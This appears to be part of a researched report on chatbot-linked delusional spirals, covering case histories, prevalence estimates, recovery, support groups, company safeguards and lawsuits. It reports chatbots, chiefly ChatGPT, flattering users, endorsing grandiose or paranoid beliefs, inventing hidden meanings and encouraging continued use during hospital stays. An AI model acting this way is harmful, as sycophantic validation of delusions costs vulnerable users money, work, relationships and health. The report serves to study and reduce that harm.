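- Hyperpersonalized generation: the chatbot builds new material out of the user's own ideas and history. One man asked ChatGPT to look for hidden messages in a receipt for Chinese food, and it claimed to find references to his mother, his former girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol.
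- Sycophancy: the chatbot approves of the user's beliefs instead of questioning them.

Separating the three is useful because a company could reduce one without reducing the others. A chatbot that never flattered anyone might still make a suspicion about a receipt more frightening by adding four details. Augustin and colleagues think sycophancy may matter most, but they present the combined effect as a hypothesis.

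They expect the spiral to work differently in different people. Someone with a psychotic illness may already jump to conclusions or see intentions where there are none, and the chatbot gives these habits more material. A previously healthy person may be more like someone who comes to believe a conspiracy theory or joins a cult, through social influence and because no one disagrees with them.

The proposed risk factors include sleep deprivation, drug use, a family history of psychosis, social isolation, treating the chatbot as a god, and schizotypy, a personality trait involving unusual beliefs and perceptions. Most come from case reports or theory. Researchers know how many patients had slept badly, for example, but not how many equally heavy users slept as badly and stayed well. Augustin and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a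 delusion.

If these features matter, cases should become more common when a company makes its chatbot more agreeable, and there is some evidence that they do. In the reports analysed by Morrin and colleagues, most of the 86 dated cases began between April and September 2025, around or after the sycophantic update to GPT-4o and the expansion of ChatGPT's memory. But the Human Line Project began collecting these reports in August 2025, when people would have remembered recent cases most easily. At Vanderbilt, clinicians recorded 24 of the 28 cases after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. That period was a little over half of the study, so an even spread would have produced fewer cases, but chatbot use was also growing quickly.

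### Deulin's "digital mirage"

Dmitry Deulin, the psychologist whom Вечерняя Москва interviewed, looks for the cause mainly in the user's life. In Life.ru's summary of the interview, he says that people who fall in love with neural networks are often stressed, anxious or depressed, and use AI as a substitute for love and company. He adds that they often have low self-esteem, unresolved trauma or troubled families, and in some cases may have a mental disorder. He calls the phenomenon a "digital mirage" and a modern form of animism, the belief that objects have souls. Nothing in the article suggests that he had met Alary or read his chats.

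Parts of this fit the clinical evidence. Østergaard's student was writing a thesis, and Ms. A was exhausted and grieving. Companionship was the most common reason for using a chatbot in the reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed, although it accounted for only 20% of them. The remark about animism also has some support, since 31% of the reports described a belief that the AI was conscious.

The evidence for love is weaker, with romantic attachment to a chatbot appearing in only 8% of the reports. Neither Morrin's group nor the Vanderbilt researchers recorded self-esteem, so their studies cannot confirm or refute that part of the explanation. Alary's treatment for post-traumatic stress came after his episode, so it is not evidence of earlier trauma.

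Stress and low self-esteem are also too common to explain much. Suppose 30% of users have low self-esteem, and it triples their yearly risk of falling ill from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. Then 9,997 of every 10,000 of them would still not fall ill that year.

Deulin's account, at least as Life.ru summarises it, leaves out lost sleep and drug use, which recur in the clinical cases. It also includes little about how the chatbot behaves. If the cause lay entirely in the user's past, making chatbots less agreeable would not help, but the evidence does not justify that conclusion.

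### How common it is

The most widely quoted figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of active users, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that gives

800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000 people.

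By February 2026 ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users. At the same rate, that would be 630,000 people, but the rate may have changed.

OpenAI estimated how many people showed signs of illness, and some of them may not have been ill. It warned that detecting something so rare means accepting some false alarms. For example, if 2,000 of every 10 million users really have such an emergency, and the system detects 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.05% of everybody else, it will flag 1,800 people correctly and about 5,000 wrongly. The total is 0.068% of users, close to OpenAI's figure, but only about a quarter of those people have the problem. These error rates are invented, but they show how a very accurate system could produce mostly false alarms. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) adds that nobody can tell from the figure whether these users had psychosis or only delusions connected with AI.

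The estimate could also be too low. OpenAI began with psychosis and mania and treated isolated delusions as less severe, so the figure may leave out people whose only symptom is a false belief. A detector might miss a user like Alary because his messages were about equations.

Even if OpenAI's figure of 560,000 is exactly right, it doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT has made ill. Roughly 1% of adults have schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. If that is also true of ChatGPT's users, about 8 million of them have one of these conditions, and 560,000 is only 7% of that number. The figure could be that high even if ChatGPT had never caused or worsened a case.

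Many stories like those in the press would also arise by coincidence. In rich countries, very roughly 25 people in 100,000 have a first psychotic episode each year. At that rate, 200,000 of 800 million users would have one each year. If only one user in a hundred is a heavy user, about 2,000 heavy users would become psychotic every year even if chatbots had no effect. A few hundred reported cases therefore do not show that chatbots have raised the number of people who become psychotic. The transcripts are better evidence of harm, because in them chatbots endorse and enlarge delusions.

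In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues measured both how the chatbot behaved and what users wrote. They used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. In 0.076% of them, about one in 1,300, they found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, meaning that Claude had confirmed a delusional belief or supplied made-up information. In 0.048% of the conversations, there were signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it.

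The 0.076% is close to OpenAI's 0.07% only by chance. OpenAI counted people in a week, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations, and one person in a spiral might have dozens. Made-up information can also mislead a healthy user. The first step of the analysis screened out purely technical conversations, which might have removed some that looked like ordinary mathematics or coding but were part of a delusion.

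Severe potential for distortion was more common when users seemed vulnerable, for instance because they were in crisis. Anthropic, whose researchers led the study, stresses that it mainly measured the potential for harm and did not confirm harm. The link with vulnerability also fits all three explanations, since a person in crisis may have been ill before the conversation began.

| Source | What the researchers counted | Rate |
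|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | Messages with such signs | 0.01% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with severe potential to distort reality | 0.076% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Aarhus University | Psychiatric patients whose chatbot use seemed harmful in any way | 0.07% |
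| Bergson and colleagues | Mental health patients whose chatbot use seemed to worsen psychosis | 0.013% |

Bergson and colleagues say that their estimate, the newest of these, "converges" with OpenAI's. This is hard to accept, because their rate is a fifth of OpenAI's rate for users and covers psychiatric patients over more than three years, not the general public in one week. None of these studies estimates how many users become ill each year who would otherwise have stayed well, which is the figure people usually want.

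### A study that could settle it

Finding out whether a chatbot causes the illness requires comparing people who differ only in the chatbot they use. Comparing heavy users with light users would not work, because an illness can itself cause heavy use. A randomised trial avoids this problem, but researchers could not ethically assign people to a chatbot they thought might make them psychotic.

A company could ethically do the reverse by recruiting heavy users who agree to join a study and randomly giving half of them a version designed to be safer, such as one that challenges grand claims, doesn't carry them from one chat to the next and encourages breaks at night. The other half would keep the ordinary version. After a year, researchers who did not know who had used which version would check medical records for new psychosis or mania. Fewer cases in the safer group would show that the chatbot's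 behaviour contributes to illness. Similar numbers would suggest that the illness usually comes first, or that the safer version wasn't different enough.

Such a trial would have to be large. If *p*₀ is the yearly risk with the safer version and *p*₁ the risk with the ordinary one, the number of people needed in each group is about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²,

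where 7.84 corresponds to the usual standards of an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the risk is 25 in 100,000 with the safer version and twice that with the ordinary one, *n* is about 94,000. The trial would need 188,000 people, which is far beyond a university hospital but only about one in 4,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users.

To separate new illness from existing vulnerability, the researchers would also need to record each person's psychiatric history, family history and drug use at the start, then see whether the safer version helped only those at high risk. Chat logs and sleep trackers worn from the start would show whether sleep, mood or chatbot use changed first. Bergson and colleagues call for prospective studies that include chat logs, and Anthropic suggests interviews, analysis of many sessions per user and randomised trials.

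Users' own ratings were not reliable enough for the trial. Sharma and colleagues found that people who regretted acting on Claude's advice tended to rate those conversations poorly, but Anthropic reports that users who had adopted false beliefs and appeared to act on them kept rating their conversations favourably.

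## How a false belief leads to lost money, work and family, and how people recover

The losses come from acting on a false belief, such as the belief that one has invented an artificial brain, rather than from simply holding it. Much of what people in these cases did would have been sensible if the belief had been true.

### Why the spending looks like investment

Suppose a man thinks his invention has a 10% chance of earning €10 million. If he spends €100,000 on it, his expected gain, meaning the average over all the ways things might turn out, is

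0.1 × 10,000,000 − 100,000 = €900,000.

If the real chance is one in a million, the same calculation gives

0.000001 × 10,000,000 − 100,000 = −€99,990.

He can be careful with money and still lose it, because his mistake is in the probability. The usual advice, to ignore money already spent and compare the next payment with what it might bring, won't help him decide when to stop. If he has lost €90,000 and still believes in the 10%, he will see another €10,000 as the price of an expected €1 million, and he will probably pay it.

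Dennis Biesma, an IT worker and author in Amsterdam, had a business plan of this kind. He had asked ChatGPT to speak as the main character of his latest book, a psychological thriller, according to an Agence France-Presse (AFP) report in Daily Sabah. The character became a persona called Eva, and he hired two developers to build an app to share her with the world. prm.ua's *Divorce, mental crisis and loss of 100 thousand euros*, a Ukrainian site's summary of his interview with the Guardian, reports that the developers charged €120 an hour and that he spent about €100,000. If all of it went on developers, it bought about 833 hours, or a little over ten weeks of full-time work by two people, so he could have lost the money that quickly without anyone cheating him.

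Some people spend money on a false belief without expecting to get rich. James, who lives in upstate New York, paid $900 for a computer setup because he believed that ChatGPT was alive and that he had to free it from OpenAI, as he explained in Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026).

### Urgency, and the family's doubts

A project also seems urgent to someone who believes it will save people or change the world. Chad Nicholls, a software engineer, believed that he and ChatGPT were training all language models to feel empathy. He told Harrison Dupré, in *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions*, that the chatbot had called him uniquely qualified and said he had a duty to protect others. At the peak he talked to it from six in the morning until two at night, leaving four hours for sleep. Going to bed or to work can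 feel selfish to someone who thinks other people's safety depends on him. Biesma gave up his freelance work, so he lost income while he was paying the developers.

Relatives are often the first to object, and the person can easily explain their objections by saying they don't understand. This is partly true, since they haven't read the hundreds of pages that he has. And if he expects his wife to doubt the idea whether it is good or bad, her doubt will barely change his mind, because its likelihood ratio under Bayes' rule is close to 1.

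When Biesma's wife asked him not to talk about the chatbot or the app at a social event, he felt betrayed, and only Eva still seemed loyal. A relative of Etienne Brisson, a business coach in Quebec, emailed his family in March 2025 to say that he had developed a sentient AI capable of love. Within a week he had cut off everyone in the family except Brisson, who he hoped would help with the project, according to *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI* (Patriquin, 2025).

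A chatbot can also answer a doubt with a compliment. When Allan Brooks objected that he hadn't graduated from high school, ChatGPT told him that was probably why it was great that the discovery had come to someone with his "unique perspective". A relative who later raised the same objection would have been repeating one that Brooks had already dismissed.

### How outsiders can deepen the loss

Outsiders can make things worse. Alary says his investor threatened to kill him, but even a polite investor can do some harm. An inventor who has taken someone's money has promised to deliver something, so abandoning the project means breaking that promise and perhaps repaying a debt. The investment can also feel like an expert's endorsement, although the investor may know only what the inventor has said.

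Hired developers can have a similar effect without doing anything wrong. An app that lets people talk to Eva can work even if Eva isn't conscious. A competent developer could build it and bill honestly for it without ever having a reason to discuss the belief behind it, and each finished screen would make the business look more real. Neither account of Biesma's case suggests that his developers behaved badly or knew that he was ill.

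People have reacted in opposite ways to being ignored. Brooks began to lose his certainty when the authorities he had warned did not reply. Tom Millar, the former prison officer in Sudbury, Ontario, who applied to be pope, sent dozens of papers to scientific journals within weeks and went back to ChatGPT because of the lack of interest.

### Biesma, Millar and Thomas

Biesma and Millar told their stories to AFP. Adam Thomas of Oregon told his to Slate and to Longmore.

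| | Dennis Biesma, 50 | Tom Millar, 53 | Adam Thomas, 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use | Role play for his book | Letters for a compensation claim | Text for a funeral home's website |
| Belief | Eva was conscious, and an app should share her with the world | He had solved fusion energy and unified physics | The chatbot was sentient, and an "internal compass" was guiding him on a mission |
| Duration | Roughly the first half of 2025 | About six months from April 2025 | About four months in 2025 |
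| Money | About €100,000, and debts | His savings, including $10,000 for a telescope | His savings, and debts to family |
| Work | Gave up freelance IT work | Had already left the prison service | Lost his job |
| Relationships | Filed for divorce | His wife left; estranged from family and friends | No lasting break reported |
| Hospital | Two psychiatric stays, then a coma after a suicide attempt | Two involuntary psychiatric stays | None reported |
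| Exit | Doubts during the second psychiatric stay | Doubts a month after his wife left, and a news story | A night stranded in the desert |

All three began with a small practical or playful task, and none was looking for a revelation. Millar was using ChatGPT to write letters about post-traumatic stress from his prison work. When he asked it about the speed of light, he says it answered, "Nobody's ever thought of things this way." His theory grew to fill a book of nearly 400 pages. When OpenAI released GPT-5, which flattered users less, he found a way to go back to the older model.

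Thomas believed that he gave off an electromagnetic frequency that changed the people around him, and he drove into the dry east of the state to follow a sensation in his body. He insists that ChatGPT gave him no commands and only validated what he already felt. But he also recalls asking himself why, if he was doing "this thing the AI told me", it had led to nothing. The two memories are compatible if the chatbot described a destiny and left him to decide how to pursue it.

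The men's health before the episode also differed. Thomas had long struggled with his mental health and traces this to surgery at 13 that left a hollow space in his brain. Biesma had no psychiatric history. Doctors diagnosed him with bipolar disorder, but the diagnosis has never felt right to him because signs of the disorder usually appear much earlier in life.

Alary's case is most like Biesma's. Both men paid to develop something they expected to matter to the whole world, and both ended up in hospital. But Biesma describes Eva as "like a digital girlfriend", and the English accounts of Alary contain nothing similar. Alary's belief, with its equations and grand claims, is closer to Millar's, and both Alary and Millar became estranged from family and friends. No report says that Alary lost a marriage, a job or a home. Of the four cases, only Alary's involved a threat from an investor.

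### How typical such losses are

Brisson, who later founded the Human Line Project, told The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* that many people start with a great life and a year later are homeless, divorced and penniless. The 185 reports of harm collected by his group and analysed by Morrin and colleagues suggest that such cases are the extreme.

| Outcome | Users reporting on themselves (95) | Relatives and others reporting on a user (90) |
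|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Hospital admission | 20.0% | 22.2% |
| Job loss | 13.7% | 20.0% |
| Financial loss | 6.3% | 12.2% |
| Loss of home | 9.5% | 8.9% |

Financial loss appears in only 17 of the reports, although more people may have lost money without mentioning it. Isolation is far more common, at least according to relatives. Someone who talks to an attentive chatbot all day may not feel isolated, even if his wife notices that he is. Users and relatives reported hospital stays at almost the same rate, perhaps because a hospital stay is hard to overlook. However, the two groups were mostly describing different people, and relatives may be more likely to write in about the worst cases.

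### What ends the belief

A check from outside the conversation can end a false belief. Brooks's ended after he opened a fresh chat with Gemini and asked it precise technical questions. Mike Brooks, an unrelated psychologist in Texas, routinely compares the answers of several chatbots and takes their agreement as a sign of what people in general know. This is better than relying on one chatbot, but companies train their models on much of the same text, so the models can share a mistake. He also advises people to check everything.

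Other people can at least test a technical belief. Allan Brooks says spiritual and conspiratorial beliefs are much harder to challenge.

News stories have been surprisingly effective at helping people recover. James was a few paragraphs into a New York Times article about Brooks when he realised that the same thing had happened to him. Nicholls saw Brooks on CNN and noticed that ChatGPT had made very similar claims to both of them. Millar, who had already begun to question what was happening, read about another Canadian.

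A stranger's story shows a user that the chatbot praised a worthless idea as lavishly as it praised his, which his own chats cannot show him. He can therefore stop trusting the praise before anyone has found a mistake in his theory, and without losing an argument to his family.

Interrupting the conversation can also help, if the person actually stops using the chatbot. Thomas began to disentangle himself after he locked his keys in his van and slept outdoors on a stranger's futon. A hospital stay should be a longer interruption, but Biesma could still use ChatGPT during his first one, and he filed for divorce while he was there. Brisson's relative told his chatbot that doctors had locked him in for 21 days. It answered, "I haven't left you", and offered to use the time to help him write a book chapter about AI sentience.

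Taking the chatbot away does not always end the delusion. Brooks told Harrison Dupré that some people "don't need ChatGPT anymore" because they see their delusion in everything. They may need treatment for psychosis or mania, usually medication and help with sleep, which doctors can offer without first establishing what caused the illness. Sleep matters even before a diagnosis, because a person who has been awake for two days is less able to judge a proof or a bank transfer.

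Nobody knows how many people recover. In the 185 reports, Morrin and colleagues counted eight recoveries and 30 people with continuing symptoms, but most of the reports do not make the outcome clear. In the 84 that gave a duration, symptoms had lasted a median of four months.

Deleting the chatbot, as Alary reportedly did, makes it harder to slip back into the old conversation at a bad moment. But a doctor or lawyer might need the chats, so it is safer to download them first and give the file to someone else. Some people keep using chatbots. Brisson's relative still uses ChatGPT occasionally. *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of nine interviewees who had been through a spiral refused to stop because chatbots made them "too productive".

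### Grief and shame

People who come out of a delusion lose the discovery they believed in, the future they had planned around it, and a companion they thought admired them but which was a program. They still have the debts and damaged relationships. Millar wakes every night asking himself, "What have you done?" Brooks felt so ashamed and embarrassed that he had suicidal thoughts, and some of the people Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues interviewed called themselves stupid.

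The time after a person realizes the belief was false can be the most dangerous. Biesma tried to kill himself after he had understood that his beliefs were false and gone home to face what he had done. He survived and is slowly getting better, though he may have to sell the family home to pay his debts. Relatives will feel relieved when someone admits that the theory was nonsense, but that person may then need more company and medical care than before.

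Families grieve as well. A man who goes by Dex lost his marriage after his wife began communicating with what she took to be spirits in ChatGPT. Hearing former users describe how important and intimately heard they had felt made him wonder whether he had failed to give his wife that feeling.

### The Human Line Project

Brisson founded the Human Line Project at the end of March 2025, while his relative was still in hospital. He had looked for help and found almost none, so he searched Reddit for people with similar experiences and sent them questionnaires. He and a colleague, Benjamin Dorey, paid for the project with $65,000 of their savings. By November 2025 it had about 15 employees and volunteers, and Brooks, its first employee, was managing the community.

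The support group meets on Discord, a chat platform. At first it was easy to join, and some people still in crisis posted long, often AI-generated messages defending their delusions. Moderators now meet applicants on a video call before letting them in. New members write an introduction and can read everyone else's, so they quickly see how alike the stories are. If someone goes back to the chatbot, moderators follow up and let them know they can return to the group.

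Former users and relatives have separate channels, because they often need different things. A person who has just come out of a spiral may want to talk through every detail of it, sometimes still revering the chatbot, which can be very painful for someone whose wife has left because of one. Both groups can join a general weekly call. Members also make art together and share pictures of their pets. James values the disagreement and the slow replies, neither of which he got from ChatGPT.

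The moderators, who don't claim to offer therapy, say the group has kept several people from having a breakdown. This is plausible but hard to check. Brisson and Brooks report most success with people who already have doubts, and some of those people might have recovered without the group. Brooks gets as many emails from people who insist that their discoveries are real as from people like Nicholls.

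Published figures for the support group's size vary, partly because they measure different things. The group grew from about two dozen active members in July 2025 to nearly 200 by late that year. AFP reported 300 in 2026, but Michigan Public's story, updated in August 2026, still gives around 200. The project had documented almost 250 cases of harm by late 2025. The Logic reported in 2026 that the project had helped 357 people since its founding, which may include people who never joined the group or filled in a form.

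### Why its data cannot show how common the harm is

Researchers now rely heavily on the project. It supplied the 185 reports and, by Brisson's count, referred 12 of the 19 people whose chat logs Moore and colleagues studied. It has also begun preliminary work with Zeynep Tüfekçi at Princeton University. Brisson co-authored the paper by Morrin and colleagues, but the King's College London researchers coded the reports independently and the project received no fee. Two of those researchers have OpenAI funding for other work.

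The project finds many of its cases by looking for people who have already posted about harm from chatbots. This is a sensible way to find people who need help, but it can't reliably show how often chatbots hurt people. Brisson's first ten or so answers included six hospitalisations or deaths. In the later set of 185 reports, about a fifth of the people had been hospitalised. The two figures differ by a factor of almost three even though both describe people who wanted to report harm, and neither can be applied to ordinary users.

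The forms leave out people who had an odd week with a chatbot but came to no harm. They also leave out many who are still deluded, since someone who believes he has unified physics is unlikely to fill in a questionnaire about AI harm, although a relative might do it for him.

The press draws on the same people, since AFP also interviewed members and the moderators put journalists in touch with those willing to talk. A pattern that appears in the survey, the chat logs and the news stories therefore has less support than if the three sources were independent. The project also campaigns for AI companies to change their products and refers people to lawyers. This may affect which stories reach the public, but it is no reason to doubt what members say.

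### How to talk to someone in this state

The mental health experts consulted for 404 Media's *How to Talk to Someone Experiencing 'AI Psychosis'* say the first step is to recognise that someone needs help, and the hardest is to approach them carefully and with compassion. This is good advice, but a worried wife would still not know what to say to her husband.

Brisson recommends a more definite method called LEAP, which stands for listen, empathise, agree and partner. The psychologist Xavier Amador developed it for families of people with psychosis who do not believe that they are ill. With a man who is spending his savings on a world-changing formula, it might go like this:

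1. Listen: ask him to explain the project, and repeat what he says without arguing.
2. Empathise: respond to the feeling, for example by saying that it must be exhausting to carry all this alone.
3. Agree: find something that both of you accept, such as that he has hardly slept since Thursday, and agree to differ about the formula.
4. Partner: work together on a shared aim, such as a night's sleep, a doctor's appointment about the insomnia or a mathematician's opinion.

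Agreeing in this sense is different from what the chatbot did. His wife can truthfully say she sees how much the work means to him, but she should not tell him the formula is right. If he asks, she can say she doesn't think so, but that she may be mistaken.

Asking him to put off a payment for a week may also work better than telling him to cancel it. He can agree without giving up the belief, because a week's delay would make little difference if the invention really is worth millions. Someone who thinks the world is in danger may refuse even a short delay.

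The evidence for this advice is indirect. Support for using LEAP in psychosis generally comes more from clinical experience and small studies than from large trials, and nobody seems to have tested it on people whose delusions grew in conversation with a chatbot. It is still a reasonable choice, because it has few downsides and keeps the person talking to somebody other than the chatbot.

Patience is the wrong approach in an emergency. When Brisson's mother called the police about their relative, officers found a man who seemed not to have eaten or slept for days. Someone in that condition, or who talks about suicide or hurting anyone, needs urgent medical help. In Canada and the United States, people can call or text 988 at any hour to reach a suicide crisis line, either for themselves or because they are worried about someone else.

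## What companies and the law require when a user loses touch with reality

Relatives can act only once they notice a problem, and by then the person may have stopped listening to them. The company that runs the chatbot receives every message as it is sent, so its software could respond much earlier. OpenAI has added several safeguards since August 2025, but the strongest cover suicide and violence, not delusions.

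### The model's reply

A company can first intervene through the model's replies. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). More than 170 clinicians helped. OpenAI also revised its published rules for model behavior, under which models should now avoid affirming "ungrounded beliefs that potentially relate to mental or emotional distress".

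In an example that OpenAI published, a frightened user writes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The model answers that no outside force can do that, suggests ways to calm down, and encourages him to talk to a doctor, a friend or a relative. It ends by inviting him to keep talking. The invitation is kind, but it may not be what someone needs after typing all night.

OpenAI measured the improvement in three ways:

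| Measure | Psychosis, mania and similar | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in poor replies in ordinary use | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Good replies in an automated test, before and after | 27%, then 92% | 77%, then 91% | 50%, then 97% |
| Fall in poor replies compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

In the automated test for psychosis and mania, poor replies fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%. The clinicians found a much smaller drop of 39%. The two figures have different baselines, since the automated test compared the update with an earlier GPT-5. The clinicians' figure is probably the better guide, because OpenAI trained the model to follow its own guidelines and then scored the replies against them. The model may therefore have improved more at following the guidelines than at helping people. The clinicians'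 judgement also has limits, since they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI does not give the starting rate for their figure, so a 39% fall could mean a drop from 50% to about 30% or from 10% to about 6%.

Anthropic publishes the standing instructions for its Claude chatbot. The August 2025 version told Claude to avoid reinforcing a user's beliefs if it noticed signs of mania or psychosis, and to share its concerns openly. It also told Claude to stay alert even when a conversation had begun reasonably, as Alary's and Brooks's apparently did.

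A more cautious reply doesn't reduce the user's privacy, because the model has to process the message anyway. But a false alarm can be insulting. A novelist, a religious believer or an amateur with a good theorem may ask a serious question and be offered breathing exercises instead of an answer.

### Warning signs in a long conversation

THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) reports that in 2025 OpenAI admitted its safeguards worked well in short conversations but could become less reliable in long ones. This is a serious weakness because a delusional spiral can last for weeks. The company planned to make ChatGPT better at recognising distress, including when a user says they feel invincible after going without sleep.

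OpenAI has since reported progress, mainly on suicide and violence. In October 2025 it estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. It reported this result under suicide and self-harm and gave no equivalent figure for delusions.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a further change made in May 2026. A separate model now writes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger, which ChatGPT can use in later chats. In tests of long single conversations, safe replies improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, the improvements were 39% and 52% respectively. OpenAI says the work focuses on these two kinds of danger and may extend next to biology and cyber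 security.

The published evidence does not show that OpenAI has fixed the problem for delusions and mania. The company may know more than it has released. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) mentions new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

Anthropic has a similar gap. In December 2025 it described a program that scans Claude conversations for signs of suicide or self-harm and shows a banner with sources of help.

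Looking for warning signs across conversations intrudes more on privacy than replying carefully, because the company has to keep notes about the user. OpenAI says it keeps safety summaries for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns. In its own evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some probably contain mistakes. Extending them to delusions would mean keeping notes on people's unusual beliefs, many of which are harmless and some religious.

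### Breaks and a change of model

ChatGPT has shown break reminders in long sessions since August 2025. The reminder asks whether it is a good time for a break and offers a "keep chatting" option, according to techyes' *Openai chatgpt mental health guardrails break reminders*. In December 2024, Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, announced a notice that appears after an hour of use.

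Such reminders need only a clock, so they intrude very little on privacy, and a user can dismiss an unnecessary one with a click. But a user who should stop can dismiss them just as easily, and someone who thinks he is about to save the world will probably continue. OpenAI's later updates mention the reminders but don't report how many people stop.

OpenAI also moves some sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. This could help if the first model has settled into an eager persona. But if the new model receives the old conversation, it starts with weeks of praise for the user's theory in its context. A user transferred by mistake also loses the model he chose and may find the sudden change of tone upsetting.

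### Trusted contacts and human reviewers

Since May 2026, an adult has been able to name another adult whom OpenAI may alert in a crisis. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. The user chooses a contact, who must accept the invitation within a week.
2. If the software detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact.
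3. Trained staff review the situation, and OpenAI tries to do this in under an hour.
4. If the staff share the concern, the contact gets a short message that self-harm came up, without any of the conversation.

This protects privacy fairly well, and a false alarm may lead to nothing worse than an awkward phone call. But the feature responds only to self-harm, and people have to set it up while they are well enough to think of it. They can also remove the contact at any time. Someone who feels betrayed by a wife who doubts him, as Dennis Biesma did, might well remove her.

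Human reviewers can notice things that software misses, but there are far too many conversations for them to read. Going by OpenAI's estimate, about 630,000 users a week may show signs of psychosis or mania. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take

630,000 × 10 / 60 = 105,000 hours,

or the full-time work of more than 2,600 people. Many of the conversations would turn out to be false alarms, so staff would be reading the private messages of people who were not ill. Some users already object to human review. In a proposed class action, two of them allege that outside companies review millions of chats without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

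### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI also removed GPT-4o, the model most closely associated with these cases, from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. The company had admitted in 2025 that the model sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 as the default that August but restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days because many of them missed it.

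The withdrawal stops people from going back to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, as Tom Millar went back to an older model after GPT-5 appeared, but it does not guarantee that newer models are safe. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) describes a lawsuit over the death of a 15-year-old boy in April 2026, when GPT-4o was gone and the October 2025 changes were in place. His father alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death and did not end the conversation or alert anyone when the boy expressed suicidal thoughts. The suit concerns suicide rather than a grand delusion, and no court has tested the father's account, but if it is accurate, the danger was not confined to one old model.

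### Which safeguards could have reached Alary

If Alary's episode came before August 2025, ChatGPT had none of the newer safeguards. Applying today's safeguards to the steps he has described gives a rough idea of where they might have helped.

| Reported step | Safeguard most likely to act | What could prevent it from working |
|---|---|---|
| "Messing with math" | None | Nothing is wrong yet |
| Coding for days at a time | Break reminder | He can dismiss it with one click |
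| Believing that the code could change the world | A frank reply | His messages may look like ordinary technical work |
| Spending nearly $12,000 and dealing with an investor | A reply urging an independent check before he pays | He may never mention the money |
| Becoming manic | Detection of lost sleep, then a more cautious model | He may not mention his sleep, and the old praise may remain in the context |
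| Needing urgent help | Trusted contact and human review | The alerts are for self-harm |

The chatbot's best opportunity to intervene was probably when Alary began to describe his work as world-changing. It could have asked what result would prove the idea wrong and suggested showing the code to an independent programmer. This would have done little harm even if he had been right, because a good idea would have passed that scrutiny.

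A company could also look for signs of lost sleep without reading messages. If an account goes several days without a break longer than three hours, the user may not be sleeping much. Shared accounts and automated tasks would cause false alarms, so it would be sensible to start by asking the user how much he has slept.

Alary's therapist raised the alarm by calling the police. None of OpenAI's alerts notifies anyone that a user seems manic.

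### What Brooks and others allege

Alary does not appear to have sued OpenAI. He is not a plaintiff in the first twelve cases that a California court grouped together, which include Brooks's, or in the new suits from October listed in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). He may still have time to sue, because California and Ontario both normally allow two years for a personal injury claim. If he fell ill in 2025, that period would not end before 2027.

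Brooks is suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Tech Justice Law's *Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, a summary by one of the organisations representing him, lists these claims:

- **Defective design:** ChatGPT's design made it dangerous. Under strict liability, Brooks must show that the design harmed him, but he does not have to show that OpenAI was careless. California courts ask whether a product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or whether the risks of its design outweighed the benefits.
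- **Failure to warn:** OpenAI did not adequately tell users about a danger that it knew of or could have known of.
- **Negligence:** OpenAI did not take reasonable care over the design or the warnings.
- **Unfair competition:** OpenAI's business practices broke a California law against unlawful, unfair or deceptive conduct. A court can order a company to change such practices.

Brooks blames design features including memory of past conversations, flattery, the mirroring of users' emotions, and follow-up questions that keep people talking. He also alleges that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to market without meaningful safety testing. According to CP24, his complaint cites an analysis in which OpenAI's own tools flagged 83% of ChatGPT's messages for "over-validation". The figure seems to come from Steven Adler's sample of about 200 messages. The Logic reports that, according to the complaint, ChatGPT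 told Brooks a national security agency was probably watching him. He is asking for money and a change to ChatGPT.

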